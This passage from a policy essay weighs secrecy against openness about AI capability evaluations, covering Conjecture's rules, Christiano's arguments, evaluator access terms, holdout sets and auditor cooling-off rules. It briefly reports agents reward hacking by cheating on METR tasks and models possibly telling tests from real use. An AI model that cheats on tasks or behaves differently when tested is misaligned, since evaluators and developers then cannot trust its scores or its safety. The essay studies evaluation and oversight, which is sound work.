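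This doesn't show that secrecy caused the failure, since the research was speculative and might have failed just as badly in public. But outsiders still can't tell whether the ideas MIRI withheld would have helped AI developers or no one. If the ideas were useless, MIRI accepted the drawbacks of secrecy without preventing any acceleration of AI development.

Conjecture, a start-up that also works on alignment, published its own rules in 2022 for handling any information that might speed up the development of AI as capable as people. It treated even its interest in a published method for training networks faster as sensitive. Staff had to classify every project as secret, private or public. Only people on a written list could know about a secret project, while staff could discuss a private one with certain groups, such as another alignment organisation. Employees signed non-disclosure agreements,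 and Conjecture would dismiss anyone who leaked deliberately, including its senior leaders.

Conjecture justified the lists with some arithmetic. If each person keeps a secret with probability q, and they act independently, the chance that n people all keep it is q to the power n. For 30 people this gives:

| Chance that each person keeps the secret | Chance that all 30 keep it |
|---|---|
| 99% | 74% |
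| 95% | 21% |
| 90% | 4% |

So even if a researcher trusts every forecaster she knows, she has a reason to tell three of them instead of thirty. The formula assumes that each person's choice is independent of the others', but colleagues often act together, as the founders of Mechanize did. The chance that everyone keeps the secret is therefore higher than in the table, but when somebody breaks it, several people may do so at once.

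Conjecture expected its rules to reduce some sharing, but hoped that two organisations with similar rules could talk more freely because each would know what the other might repeat. It also recognised a drawback of secrecy, writing that nearly all ideas are valuable only because they help other people think. Readers raised practical worries, and one warned that waiting for outside advisers to approve a release could turn days into months, and that a chief executive who alone knew every secret would have nobody to discuss strategy with.

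Another reader asked for a report on how the rules had worked after six months, and joked that Conjecture might find it hard to write one without leaking something. Conjecture planned to review the policy every quarter but does not seem to have published any results.

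## The case for sharing openly

Paul Christiano took nearly the opposite view from MIRI and Conjecture. In July 2023 he wrote *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* at the request of ARC Evals, the team that later became METR. He wanted evaluators to publish their results, their tasks, and what they had noticed about the strengths and weaknesses of AI agents. These are language models that pursue a goal over many steps, often with tools such as a web browser. He believed this openness would make powerful AI less dangerous, even though it would also draw more investment into the field.

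### Why understanding might matter more than speed

Christiano thought that most of the risk over the next few years came from AI taking people by surprise. For example, a developer that underestimates what a thief could do with its model will spend too little on protecting it. Even careful developers may wrongly assume that a model can't tell a test from real use, and then trust a reassuring test result that they should have doubted.

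Governments also react to what AI systems can do. Christiano expected information about capabilities to matter more for policy than for investment, unless an obvious near-disaster came first. He guessed that a realistic improvement in understanding could cut the risk by tens of percent, though he said this was hard to quantify.

He accepted that accurate information also speeds up AI, because it attracts investors and shows researchers which weaknesses to work on. But he thought critics exaggerated this effect. People who build language models already have a good sense of what the models can do, so published results mostly inform outsiders. Developers were already pushing so hard that they were running short of chips and trained staff, so one more enthusiast made less difference than the first few had. Different people also tend to find the same useful ideas independently. Chain of thought,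 for example, appeared several times within two months of GPT-3's release, so others would soon have found it even if one evaluator had kept quiet.

A METR employee, speaking personally, has since defended publishing time horizons on similar grounds. A reader had worried that METR's well-known graph would give AI companies a target. The employee replied that the companies already aim for AI that improves itself, while the public doesn't know this could be feasible within a few years, so the public learns more from the graph than the companies do. METR had still taken some small precautions, such as not publishing a leaderboard.

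In 2023 a commenter on Christiano's post had the same worry about competition and suggested publishing only the best score that any model achieved on each task. Policymakers would then learn what AI could do, and no company could advertise that it had come first. But outsiders couldn't tell which company's model needed stronger precautions.

Christiano made what he called a "wild guess" that the benefits of sharing were 5 to 10 times the harm from acceleration. He had no data behind this figure, but it shows how wrong he could be before his conclusion changed. Sharing would still be worthwhile if the benefits were half what he thought, or if the harm were three times as large. If both were true, the ratio would fall by a factor of six, to between about 0.8 and 1.7, which is roughly break-even.

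He also believed that most researchers who think about AI safety agreed with him. A few weeks later, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy asked 47 senior people working to reduce AI risk whether she should fund better measurements of what AI systems can do. Thirty replied. Of these, 25 were positive or leaned that way, one leaned negative, and four had no idea. The survey was not ideal, since the grantmaker chose whom to ask, the replies were not anonymous, and she was married to Christiano. But she deliberately included people from MIRI, who were among the most likely to object.

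Soares, who had announced MIRI's policy of secrecy, was one of the four who had no idea. He feared that evaluations would give people a false sense of security, and he saw no workable plan for what to do once AI became dangerous. If he is right, publishing has smaller benefits than Christiano thought, even if it barely speeds up AI.

ARC Evals' *Managing risks of our own work*, from August 2023, explained why the team had left so much out of its account of testing GPT-4 and Claude. The team's best guess was that a fuller account would have reduced risk and that most stakeholders would have approved. It withheld the details because some reviewers of the draft had significant concerns.

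### One day now for half a day later

Christiano also argued that speeding up AI agents might do little harm, or even some good. In 2023 companies were spending billions of dollars on larger models, and he thought they might be spending far less on turning those models into agents. If so, there was an overhang, meaning a backlog of easy improvements to agents that companies would make quickly once they invested more. Making those improvements early would leave fewer for later, so progress would be slower when models are more powerful.

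He guessed that if better agents speed up AI progress by one day now, slower progress later would give back about half a day. He also guessed that a day once AI systems are very powerful is worth about twice as much for safety as a day now, because more researchers will be working on the problem and they will be able to study real failures.

If r is the number of days given back and v is the value of a later day compared with a day now, the net effect, measured in today's days, is:

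net effect = (r × v) − 1

Christiano's guesses give (0.5 × 2) − 1 = 0, so the acceleration does neither harm nor good. But he was sympathetic to values of r from 0 to 0.9, and thought v might be well above 2.

| Days given back (r) | Later day worth the same (v = 1) | Worth twice as much (v = 2) | Worth four times as much (v = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.25 | −0.75 | −0.5 | 0 |
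| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | +1 |
| 0.75 | −0.25 | +0.5 | +2 |
| 0.9 | −0.1 | +0.8 | +2.6 |

The acceleration is good when r is above 1/v and harmful when it is below. If a later day is worth twice as much as a day now, the threshold is 0.5, which is Christiano's best guess for r. The acceleration is then slightly harmful if 0.4 days come back and slightly good if 0.6 do. If a later day is worth no more than a day now, speeding up is harmful across his whole range.

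Christiano gave the example of humanity training GPT-4 in 2012, for $250 million, on a larger number of worse computers. He thought the world would have been safer, because further progress would have been harder to make and easier to regulate. But he didn't think this justified speeding up AI in 2023, because by then society was working much harder to understand and adapt to AI, and he believed acceleration in general did more harm than good. He also strongly discouraged anyone from improving agents for the sake of safety, since AI companies would make the same improvements without help. So his arithmetic is a reason to worry less about a side effect of publishing, but it doesn't justify founding a company to speed up agents.

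One commenter objected that people who work on agents now will be better at building them later, when they have stronger models. In that case, speeding up now also speeds up later progress, and r could be negative. Christiano thought the previous ten years of AI were evidence against this, but he didn't give details. Another commenter noted that the trade works only if the next big jump in capabilities is not itself catastrophic, since otherwise there may be no later period in which to get the time back.

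*The Agency Overhang* starts from much the same idea but reaches the opposite conclusion about publishing. It argues that models like GPT-4 are already so capable that making them better agents is dangerous. It concludes that researchers should study agents under tight security and not publish results about what the agents can do. Both sides agree that the easy improvements exist but disagree about whether it is safe for anyone to make them.

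Another commenter thought the most important question was what people would have done anyway. He gave the example of ChaosGPT, an agent that a user had told to destroy humanity. If somebody is going to build such an agent as soon as a model comes out, an evaluator who builds one first in a controlled setting adds almost no danger and learns something useful. Building a better version that nobody else would have tried is harder to justify, but evaluators often can't tell in advance which of the two they are doing.

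### What has changed since 2023

Companies no longer neglect agents. In June 2025, SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* described AI laboratories' spending on reinforcement learning, now a main way of improving agents, as generally small. By January 2026, *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) described the laboratories as "laser focused" on scaling it up and credited reinforcement learning with major gains in capability. The market that Mechanize entered grew out of this spending.

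Christiano's own reasoning implies that speeding up agents is now more harmful than it was. He observed in a footnote that r must average zero across all kinds of AI progress, because speeding up everything by a day makes powerful AI arrive a day earlier. So r is positive for neglected areas and negative for heavily funded ones. If r for agents has fallen from 0.5 to 0, a day of acceleration now loses a full day. If it has fallen to −0.2 and a later day is still worth twice as much, the loss is 1.4 days.

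But the same spending also makes a published test result less likely to speed up AI by a whole day. Companies that have already committed billions of dollars don't need an evaluator to persuade them that agents are worth building. So each day of acceleration probably does more harm than in 2023, but a typical publication probably causes less acceleration. Christiano's arithmetic can't show which change matters more, because it assumes a day of acceleration and leaves out how much publishing it takes to cause one.

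He was also wrong about how safe agents would be. He expected them to work in small, human-like steps that people could read. He thought they might become as useful as people before they did any serious reward hacking, which means getting a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. In June 2025 METR reported increasingly clear examples of models cheating on its tasks. By 2026 the problem was bad enough that METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depended mostly on how it counted the cheating.

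Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, had predicted part of this in a reply to Christiano's post. He wrote that developers would probably train agents by reinforcement learning on complicated tasks from start to finish, and that such agents would be hard to check. Christiano guessed that this kind of training would make at most a marginal difference. He correctly bet that models would gain more and more from writing out their reasoning, but he was wrong about how developers would improve that reasoning. According to *Two kinds of test-time scaling* (Tillman, 2026), long chains of thought have probably made general AI progress faster, but models learned to produce them mainly through reinforcement learning.

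Cheating agents also strengthen Christiano's main argument. A reader who sees a high score needs to know whether the model did the task or found a way around it, and a developer needs to know this before trusting its own tests. Only someone who has looked closely at the attempts can tell. The details that ARC Evals left out in 2023, such as transcripts and descriptions of how the agents behaved, are therefore more useful to outsiders now.

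In the original discussion, one commenter accepted that understanding AI is valuable but doubted that speeding up agents is harmless. Christiano replied that either belief alone was enough to support sharing. The belief that speeding up agents is harmless now looks wrong, so his case has to rest on the value of understanding AI and on his claim that people who already build AI learn the least from what evaluators publish.

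A more recent example supports both points. In November 2026 METR analysed data that OpenAI had newly published on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text during the first stage of its training. The loss had been falling several times faster since early 2026 than in 2022–2025. METR discussed how to interpret this and what further data would help. Outsiders had little chance of noticing the change until OpenAI published the figures. Rivals may have learned that faster progress was possible, but they couldn't learn how to achieve it from the loss figures alone.

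### The risk of an intellectual bubble

The other argument for openness is that it helps keep forecasters who aren't AI safety advocates well informed. The Epoch employee who warned Leong of an intellectual bubble thought it would be bad for the AI safety community to rely only on forecasts by "card-carrying AI safety advocates". Leong wanted people to keep listening to the best forecasters even if safety funders stopped paying them, but a forecaster who loses both funding and access to inside information probably won't stay among the best for long.

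aog, a forum writer who disagreed with many of the views common at Epoch, praised it for having its own intellectual culture. People's views on artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can do) seemed to aog "suspiciously correlated", as if they had spread through friends and popular writing more than through independent reasoning. Epoch's staff tended to expect that advanced AI would take longer, and were more optimistic about aligning it. A group like that can work out what follows from its assumptions without having to defend them in every conversation, and it may see mistakes that people elsewhere have stopped noticing.

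For example, suppose that AI will first be able to do a certain job in 2036, and four forecasters with different approaches predict 2030, 2034, 2040 and 2044. They are wrong by 6, 2, 4 and 8 years, or 5 years on average. But two are too early and two are too late, so the errors mostly cancel when the forecasts are averaged. The average is 2037, which is wrong by only one year.

Now suppose that a funder who expects AI to arrive soon keeps the two forecasters who said 2030 and 2034, and replaces the others with people who say 2029 and 2031. These four are wrong by 6, 2, 7 and 5 years, so their average error is 5 years, the same as the first four. But because they are all too early, their errors don't cancel out, and their average forecast of 2031 is also wrong by 5 years. The funder may also become more confident because all four agree.

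More generally, suppose each forecaster's error has a standard deviation (roughly its typical size) of 6 years, and any two forecasters' errors have a correlation of c, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they are always the same. The typical error of the average of n forecasts is then 6 × √(c + (1 − c)/n) years.

| Number of forecasters | Unrelated errors (c = 0) | Partly shared errors (c = 0.5) | Identical errors (c = 1) |
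|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 years | 6.0 years | 6.0 years |
| 4 | 3.0 years | 4.7 years | 6.0 years |
| 9 | 2.0 years | 4.5 years | 6.0 years |
| 100 | 0.6 years | 4.3 years | 6.0 years |

Four forecasters whose errors are unrelated do better than a hundred whose errors are half shared. Picking forecasters because they agree with one another is likely to push the correlation between their errors towards 1, and at that point hiring more of them wastes money.

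In practice, different forecasters' errors are never completely unrelated. A mistake in Epoch's data could also mislead forecasters who disagree with its staff but use its research, as *AI 2027* does. Epoch's staff also share many assumptions with each other, as aog's description shows. An organisation made up only of people like the founders of Mechanize would be another bubble. The benefit comes from having several groups that reason differently and readers who compare them.

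Telling some forecasters less can also make the average worse. Suppose the insiders in the example stop talking to the two forecasters who said 2040 and 2044, because they seem too relaxed about AI. Those two forecasters miss some recent progress and now say 2046 and 2050. The average of the original four moves from 2037 to 2040, so its error grows from one year to four. The insiders may then take the poor forecasts as proof that relaxed people are bad at forecasting.

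The bubble argument is a good reason to share information with people of different opinions, but a forecaster doesn't need every kind of secret to make an independent forecast. To predict when AI will do a job, a forecaster benefits greatly from knowing how often current models succeed at it and how quickly they are improving, and much less from having a copy of the grader. The argument therefore supports giving optimists the same findings as everyone else, but offers little support for giving them valuable training material.

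### Publishing findings and passing on methods

Christiano's list of things to share included tasks as well as results, but his reasons fit results much better. A policymaker can learn from a published score that AI systems now do a certain kind of office work. She would learn hardly anything more from the grader's code, but a company selling RL environments would want it. Christiano claimed that builders learn the least from what is shared, but they would learn the most from a grader.

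One reason for evaluators to share their tasks with other researchers is that someone has to check that the tests are sound. But once a task is public, people may write up solutions that end up in the training data of future models. METR told people writing tasks for it that it would probably not publish the full details of every task, though it might share some privately with researchers. Limiting access this way protects the test, but it gives the researchers who receive the tasks something that other people would pay for.

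Methods have also become more valuable since 2023. One reader of Christiano's post drew from it a rule about what to share. Evaluation results were good to share, and techniques for training base models (models after only their first stage of training) were bad to share. Prompts, agent designs and techniques for further training were fine as long as they didn't make the model's thinking harder to follow. That rule was reasonable when getting more out of a trained model mostly meant clever prompting, but it is riskier now that further training, through reinforcement learning, produces so much of the progress.

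Habryka set a better limit when he answered the Open Philanthropy survey. He leaned towards supporting the funding, but thought it would be bad if it paid for something like a $5 million training run to teach a frontier model to act in a wide variety of game environments. He was fairly comfortable with runs costing less than about $1 million. RL environments are made for nearly all of what he objected to.

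Private disclosure is the hardest kind of sharing to defend on Christiano's grounds. He expected benefits because a published result reaches voters, officials and safety researchers as well as investors. If an evaluator tells one forecaster over lunch which tasks make the best training material, none of those people learn anything, and the forecaster gains an advantage over everyone else. Publishing is also defensible partly because AI companies already know most of what evaluators publish. They are much less likely to know something an evaluator has told only one person.

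Some private conversations lead to public knowledge. Barber and Denain, for example, published what their interviewees told them about how developers buy training tasks. Christiano's argument applies fairly well to such conversations, because the public gets most of the benefit. It applies less well if the forecaster publishes a general account and keeps the most useful details for a company of his own.

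## The case for sharing under written conditions

A middle option between open sharing and exclusion is to give forecasters the information they need for their work once they have agreed in writing what they won't do with it. Open sharing is hardest to defend when one forecaster learns something valuable in private, and excluding forecasters requires guessing which ones will misuse what they learn. On this view, written conditions make both trust and exclusion unnecessary, as long as the duties are specific and somebody can check whether forecasters have kept them.

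As in the case for sharing less, telling him is worthwhile only if the benefit is greater than the chance of misuse times the harm. Suppose the benefit is worth 3, the harm 100, and the chance 5%. The expected harm is 5, so she should keep quiet. Now suppose a written agreement cuts the chance to 2%, but lawyers' time and delay reduce the benefit to 2.5. The expected harm is now 2, so she can tell him.

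An agreement also helps screen recipients without testing their beliefs. A forecaster who plans to found an AI company will hesitate to sign a promise not to, while an optimist with no such plan loses little by signing.

Many other industries already have independent auditors who see confidential information and publish conclusions that outsiders can rely on. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that AI needs them too.

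### A narrow duty and a broad one

A doctor must keep a patient's record confidential, but she may use what she learned from one patient when she treats the next. She may also campaign for higher tobacco taxes even if one of her patients owns a tobacco company. A general duty of loyalty to anyone who tells her something would forbid that campaign.

For AI research, a duty as narrow as the doctor's might read: "For 18 months, the recipient will not use the 40 tasks and graders on the attached list to make, sell or advise on training material." The clause names the material, the forbidden uses and how long the duty lasts. In a dispute, an arbitrator would compare the 40 tasks with whatever the recipient sells. A promise "not to use anything learned here to accelerate AI" would be far harder to enforce, because the arbitrator would have to work out when an AI capability would have arrived without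 the information.

The narrow duty doesn't cover experience, and neither did Barnett's denial. If the founders of Mechanize benefited mainly from having learned how models fail, such a contract would have allowed everything they did. One participant in the argument over Mechanize thought that people can't really restrict how they use what they know, and that patents and non-compete clauses are only slightly effective.

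People share much of the most useful information in informal conversations, and nobody will sign a contract before having one. But a forecasting group can write duties into its employment contracts and publish the wording. If Besiroglu's group had done this, a researcher who talked to him in 2024 would have known what he had promised without having to ask him for anything.

### Confidentiality terms and use restrictions

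A confidentiality term forbids the recipient from passing information on. It works best for documents, code and other things that someone has to copy, because the developer can watch for copying. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that an agreement with embedded evaluators could include company-managed devices, escorted access, activity logs and terms for revoking access. It also warns that too much developer control over the evaluators' notes and records could make the findings less independent or less believable. None of these controls limits how an evaluator uses what she remembers.

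The terms should also specify what the developer's own staff may tell evaluators. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October 2026 over its rules on sensitive information, and that two of them believe the reason was how they had communicated with evaluators.

A use restriction covers what confidentiality leaves out, and it can bind either side. The clearest current example binds developers. SecureBio, which tests AI models for biological risks, doesn't allow companies to train on any part of its evaluations. It puts canary strings into its test files and checks for leaked tasks. A canary string is a sequence of characters so unusual that it should appear nowhere else. A web search for the string finds leaked copies, and a model that can reproduce it was probably trained on one.

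The same kind of clause could bind a forecaster or a former evaluator, but it would be harder to check. Someone could rewrite a task in his own words, leaving out the canary string, or remember only the trick that made the task hard, without copying anything. As well as relying on promises, SecureBio withholds solutions and scoring information from companies and reports only summary statistics, so that a developer can't see which tasks to work on.

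### Tiered access and holdout sets

Tiered access gives people more or less detail depending on what their work requires. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR read a private version of the report and a lot of other unpublished data, while the public got a redacted version. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public learned that a well-informed outsider partly disagreed with Anthropic, without the data going to Anthropic's rivals.

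Tiers reduce the number of people who could misuse the best material. But the people in the top tier could also make the most commercial use of it, so tiers work better with a use restriction.

Tiers also give power to whoever assigns them. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines who designed the tests in 12 African evaluation projects and who controlled the computing power, data, funding and model access behind them. Evaluators who controlled only the test design had at most partial independence. In a joint exercise by several governments' AI safety institutes in 2025, Kenya's institute wrote tasks on fraud and phishing, but there is no record that it ran any of the models. A forecaster in a low tier may similarly be able to suggest questions but not check the answers.

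A holdout set protects the evaluator from the developer. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that researchers have concentrated on developers' security and often overlooked evaluators' need for privacy. The American standards agency NIST is now trying holdout testing on a larger scale. Developers can submit models for testing on data that was unavailable during training, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

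SecureBio regularly compares models' scores on its holdout sets with their scores on its other tasks. Suppose a model solves 70 of 100 shared tasks but only 45 of 100 held-out tasks of the same difficulty. A gap that large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times, so the developer has probably trained on the shared tasks or very similar ones. With only 20 tasks in each set, the same percentages would be 14 and 9 correct answers, a gap that would occur by chance about one time in ten. A small evaluator may therefore be unable to prove that a developer broke its promise.

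A holdout set doesn't prevent the people who wrote it from leaving to sell training tasks. A developer could then buy problems from them that closely resemble the hidden ones.

### Interests, investments and later jobs

Disclosure of interests helps readers decide how far to trust a finding. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most of the evaluation reports it examined left out the auditors' backgrounds and conflicts of interest. Better disclosure would help with bias, but it wouldn't stop anyone from using the information they receive. It also covers only existing interests, so an evaluator who first thinks of founding a company next year has no such plan to disclose today.

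A limit on investing goes further because it removes the financial interest. Someone who isn't allowed to hold shares in AI developers has no reason to flatter one of them to protect her savings, and she can't trade on a test result before the public sees it. But a limit on investing would not have stopped Besiroglu from founding Mechanize, because he didn't need shares in any AI developer to do so.

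A cooling-off period is the only one of these measures that deals directly with what people do after they leave. It gives their knowledge time to go out of date. If the commercial value of what someone knows halves every h months, the share left after t months is 0.5^(t/h).

| Value halves every | Left after 6 months | Left after 12 months | Left after 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 25% | 6% | 0.4% |
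| 6 months | 50% | 25% | 6% |
| 24 months | 84% | 71% | 50% |

Nobody has measured these rates. The rate in the top row might apply to news of which model a developer will release next, and the rate in the bottom row to skill at writing graders that models can't cheat. If so, a one-year wait would remove nearly all the value of the news but less than a third of the value of the skill.

The wording of a ban matters as much as its length. Besiroglu joined Google about 16 months after leaving Epoch, so a one-year ban on working for a developer would not have affected him, but a one-year ban on selling training material would have delayed his part in Mechanize until April 2026.

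Most contracts that keep a person out of a lawful job or business are also unenforceable in California, where METR and many AI companies are based. A confidentiality clause is much more likely to be enforceable there.

### Publication rights

Publication rights determine who decides what an evaluator may tell the public. They mainly protect findings from suppression by a developer, but their exceptions can also limit acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows both effects. Anthropic could redact anything not already public, but METR could tell readers that it had done so and whether a finding depended heavily on the missing material.

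METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish added that the details were commercially sensitive and might give others "a roadmap" for going faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

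This is probably the best example so far of what written conditions can achieve. The public learned that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its rivals didn't learn how. But a wish to avoid accelerating others and a wish to avoid losing money would justify the same redactions, and an outsider can't tell which mattered more.

Other evaluators have negotiated different terms. Apollo Research agreed in November 2026 to place six people inside OpenAI for four months. According to the terms quoted by the blogger Zvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may tell readers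 so. The confirmation requirement guards against errors and leaks, but it could keep a true and important remark out of the report.

### The September pledges and the evaluators' own rules

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to embed evaluators with the same access as employees. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that later that month six AI companies signed a White House accord that included a voluntary promise to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. None of these promises specified who would pay the evaluators or on what terms they would work.

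Evaluators proposed some terms within a week of the pledges. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) is an open letter dated 18 September, with more than 100 signatories. They include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and also the heads of several evaluation groups that might get the work. The letter has five conditions:

- Evaluators should be independent. AI companies should not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make payment depend on what they find.
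- Companies should embed several organisations with different expertise and let them publish their disagreements.
- Evaluators should be open about their methods, access and findings. Companies may redact only for a limited time and only to protect a few interests, such as security and intellectual property.
- Companies should not retaliate against evaluators, whose funding should be safe even after an unflattering report.
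- Evaluators should get access equivalent to that of highly privileged employees, except to data belonging to customers and other third parties.

Nearly all of these conditions address bias. The redaction rule protects trade secrets from publication, and the ban on other business keeps an evaluation group from selling anything else to a developer it is evaluating. But although the signatories are asking for the fullest access any outsider has had, no condition limits what an individual evaluator may do afterwards, such as founding a company or joining a rival a month later. Developers may well restrict this in their own contracts to protect their secrets, but they have little reason to object if an evaluator they like comes to work for them.

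OpenAI signed its first embedding agreements on 16 November, with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization gets the access OpenAI thinks it needs for its evaluation. Zvi welcomed the agreements but argued that they fall short of what Altman promised. This tiered access protects secrets better than the access described in the letter, but makes it harder to find problems that nobody thought to look for.

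The signatories cite the forum's AEF-1 standard as an example of terms that companies and evaluators could adopt more widely. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) credits it to Conrad Stosz, Karson Elmgren, Charles Foster and others, and dates the latest update of version 1 to 4 December 2025. In Adan and colleagues' summary of the standard, a credible evaluator needs at least the freedom to put any query to a model, and ideally access to its internals. The evaluator also needs enough computing power and time, and control over the scope, the methods and the presentation of the results. The standard bars developers from controlling their evaluators, and requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest and publish a policy on them. These rules are again safeguards against bias, and they do not cover later commercial use.

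Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* shows how one non-profit evaluator applies the standard. Personal donations from OpenAI employees made up 6% of Transluce's revenue in 2025, and those from Anthropic employees made up 32%. The donations had no conditions attached, and the companies paid Transluce nothing. Transluce had not done any paid evaluations when it last updated the policy, in November 2026.

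Staff may not evaluate a developer's systems if they work for the developer, or if they, their spouse or a dependant have a significant financial interest in it. Transluce holds no equity in AI developers and accepts no money that would give a funder editorial control.

These are strong rules about bias, and the published percentages let readers judge for themselves. Still, 38% of Transluce's revenue came from people at two companies it may evaluate. If Anthropic's shares rise, its employees have more to give away, so Transluce may gain without owning any shares. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that AI companies pay jointly into a fund for assessments. This would make an evaluator less dependent on any one developer, though it would still depend on developers as a group.

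The policy does not restrict later jobs or later use of information. A Transluce researcher could fully comply with it, resign, and start selling RL environments the next day, though her employment contract might forbid that.

### Bak-Coleman's criticisms of AEF-1

The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman, the sharpest critic of these rules, thinks they don't even control bias. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), he traced the money and careers behind the forum's twelve member organisations. He found that billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities set up evaluators, and staff move between all three. He asked how people would feel if the companies were BP and Shell and the evaluator was a group called "Cleaner Futures". People involved in the forum's work then pointed him to AEF-1, and after reading it he wrote a second post.

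*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) quotes the standard's question about whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work" for the developer or its direct competitors. Somebody who left the developer last month, or who has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. The journal PNAS, by contrast, asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman gives the example of Tom Cunningham, who left OpenAI for METR and is credited in METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI. The report's AEF-1 checklist does not mention his earlier job.

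He is right about that question, but the standard also has a general requirement to disclose potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation, and a pending job offer is surely one. One of his own examples suggests that evaluators can read the requirement that way. During METR's October assessment of Anthropic, one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR answered no to the employment question but still disclosed the talks, and its disclosures are Bak-Coleman's source for them. A less scrupulous evaluator could leave such talks out and still complete the checklist, which is a good reason to add a question about past jobs and pending offers.

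Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 bars control by the developer under evaluation but not by its competitors. The wording he quotes supports him, although he notes that evaluators must disclose any equity a competitor holds in them. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire now assesses OpenAI, but there is no public evidence that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. The forum's letter is stricter than its standard on this point because it rules out ownership or governance by frontier AI companies in general, but it doesn't specify whether a small investment counts as ownership.

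His complaint that donors may hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies is harder to dismiss. None of the clauses he quotes covers a donor's shareholdings. Transluce's policy is better, but it counts as "developer employees" only people who worked for a developer when they donated. That definition leaves out outside investors and someone who left Anthropic last month and donates the proceeds of her shares.

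The forum does not appear to have replied publicly to either post. A few more questions on the checklist would easily close most of the gaps Bak-Coleman found. But they would barely address later commercial use, because he, like the forum, is concerned with whether evaluators' findings are honest. His point about pending job offers is the main one that bears on both honesty and commercial use.

### Early access to official statistics

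Governments have long had to control valuable information. An American crop report can move the price of wheat within seconds, so anyone who sees it early can make money. In 1905 the US Department of Agriculture discovered that one of its officials had been passing cotton estimates to speculators. The department now prepares its most sensitive reports in a lock-up. Staff work in a sealed part of the building, without telephones or internet access, and stay there until the reports are released.

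The law behind the lock-up covers both disclosure and use. Section 1902 of the federal criminal code makes it a crime for an official to pass on protected crop information before its release, or to speculate in the crop before then, even if he tells nobody. Either crime carries up to ten years in prison. The law punishes only people who actually knew about the rules they broke.

Other economic figures have similar protection. A federal directive from 1985 let the president see the main indicators early, through his chief economic adviser, and told other executive-branch staff not to comment until an hour after release. Until 2020 reporters could read the monthly jobs figures half an hour early in a closed room, with no way to send their stories until 8.30. In 2017 Britain's Office for National Statistics ended routine early access to its figures for ministers and officials.

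Supporters of written conditions want something close to this. The rules specify the information, who may see it, which uses are forbidden and the minute the duty ends. AI developers could copy them for unpublished test scores and release dates. A forecaster might learn a model's score a week early, on condition that he not publish or trade until the model comes out. Such conditions will matter more once anyone can buy shares in Anthropic, which is preparing to list on the stock market.

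The comparison fails for training material and know-how. A crop estimate is worthless to a speculator once everyone has it, but a developer may never publish its graders, and the skill of writing them stays valuable for years. A trade also leaves a record of name, time and price that an investigator can compare with the time of release, whereas there is no such record when a start-up makes better graders because of something its founder saw. And a forecaster who breaks a contract risks only a lawsuit, unless he has also broken trade secret or insider trading law.

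### Cooling-off rules for auditors

Financial auditors look more like evaluators, since they examine a company's confidential records and report to outsiders. They may also hope to work for the company one day. Enron's chief accounting officer, for example, had come from Arthur Andersen, the firm that audited Enron. After Enron collapsed, Congress introduced a cooling-off period in section 206 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002.

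The rule restricts the audit firm. When an accountant becomes a company's finance chief, her old firm may not audit the company if she worked on its audit during the year before the new audit began. She can still take the job, but the company then has to find another auditor, so both the company and the firm have a reason to make her wait. Regulators extended the rule to other jobs with influence over the accounts and exempted people who had spent ten hours or fewer on the audit. The European Union restricts the accountant directly, by making lead auditors of listed companies wait two years before taking a senior post at a company they audited.

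An AI evaluator could adopt the American version without conflicting with California's law, because the rule doesn't stop anyone from taking a job. METR, for example, could promise not to assess a developer for a year after one of its evaluators moves there to work on safety reports. That would address the job talks that Bak-Coleman criticised. But there are thousands of audit firms, and very few evaluation groups have METR's access. If four developers each hired a METR evaluator for such work in the same year, METR could assess none of them.

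Auditors' cooling-off rules were also written to prevent bias. They keep an auditor from going easy on a future employer, and her old colleagues from going easy on her. But the day after an audit, she may take what she has learned to the client's competitor or to a company of her own, as long as she keeps the client's secrets. A similar rule at Epoch would not have applied to Mechanize's founders, because they didn't go to work for a company whose claims they had been checking.

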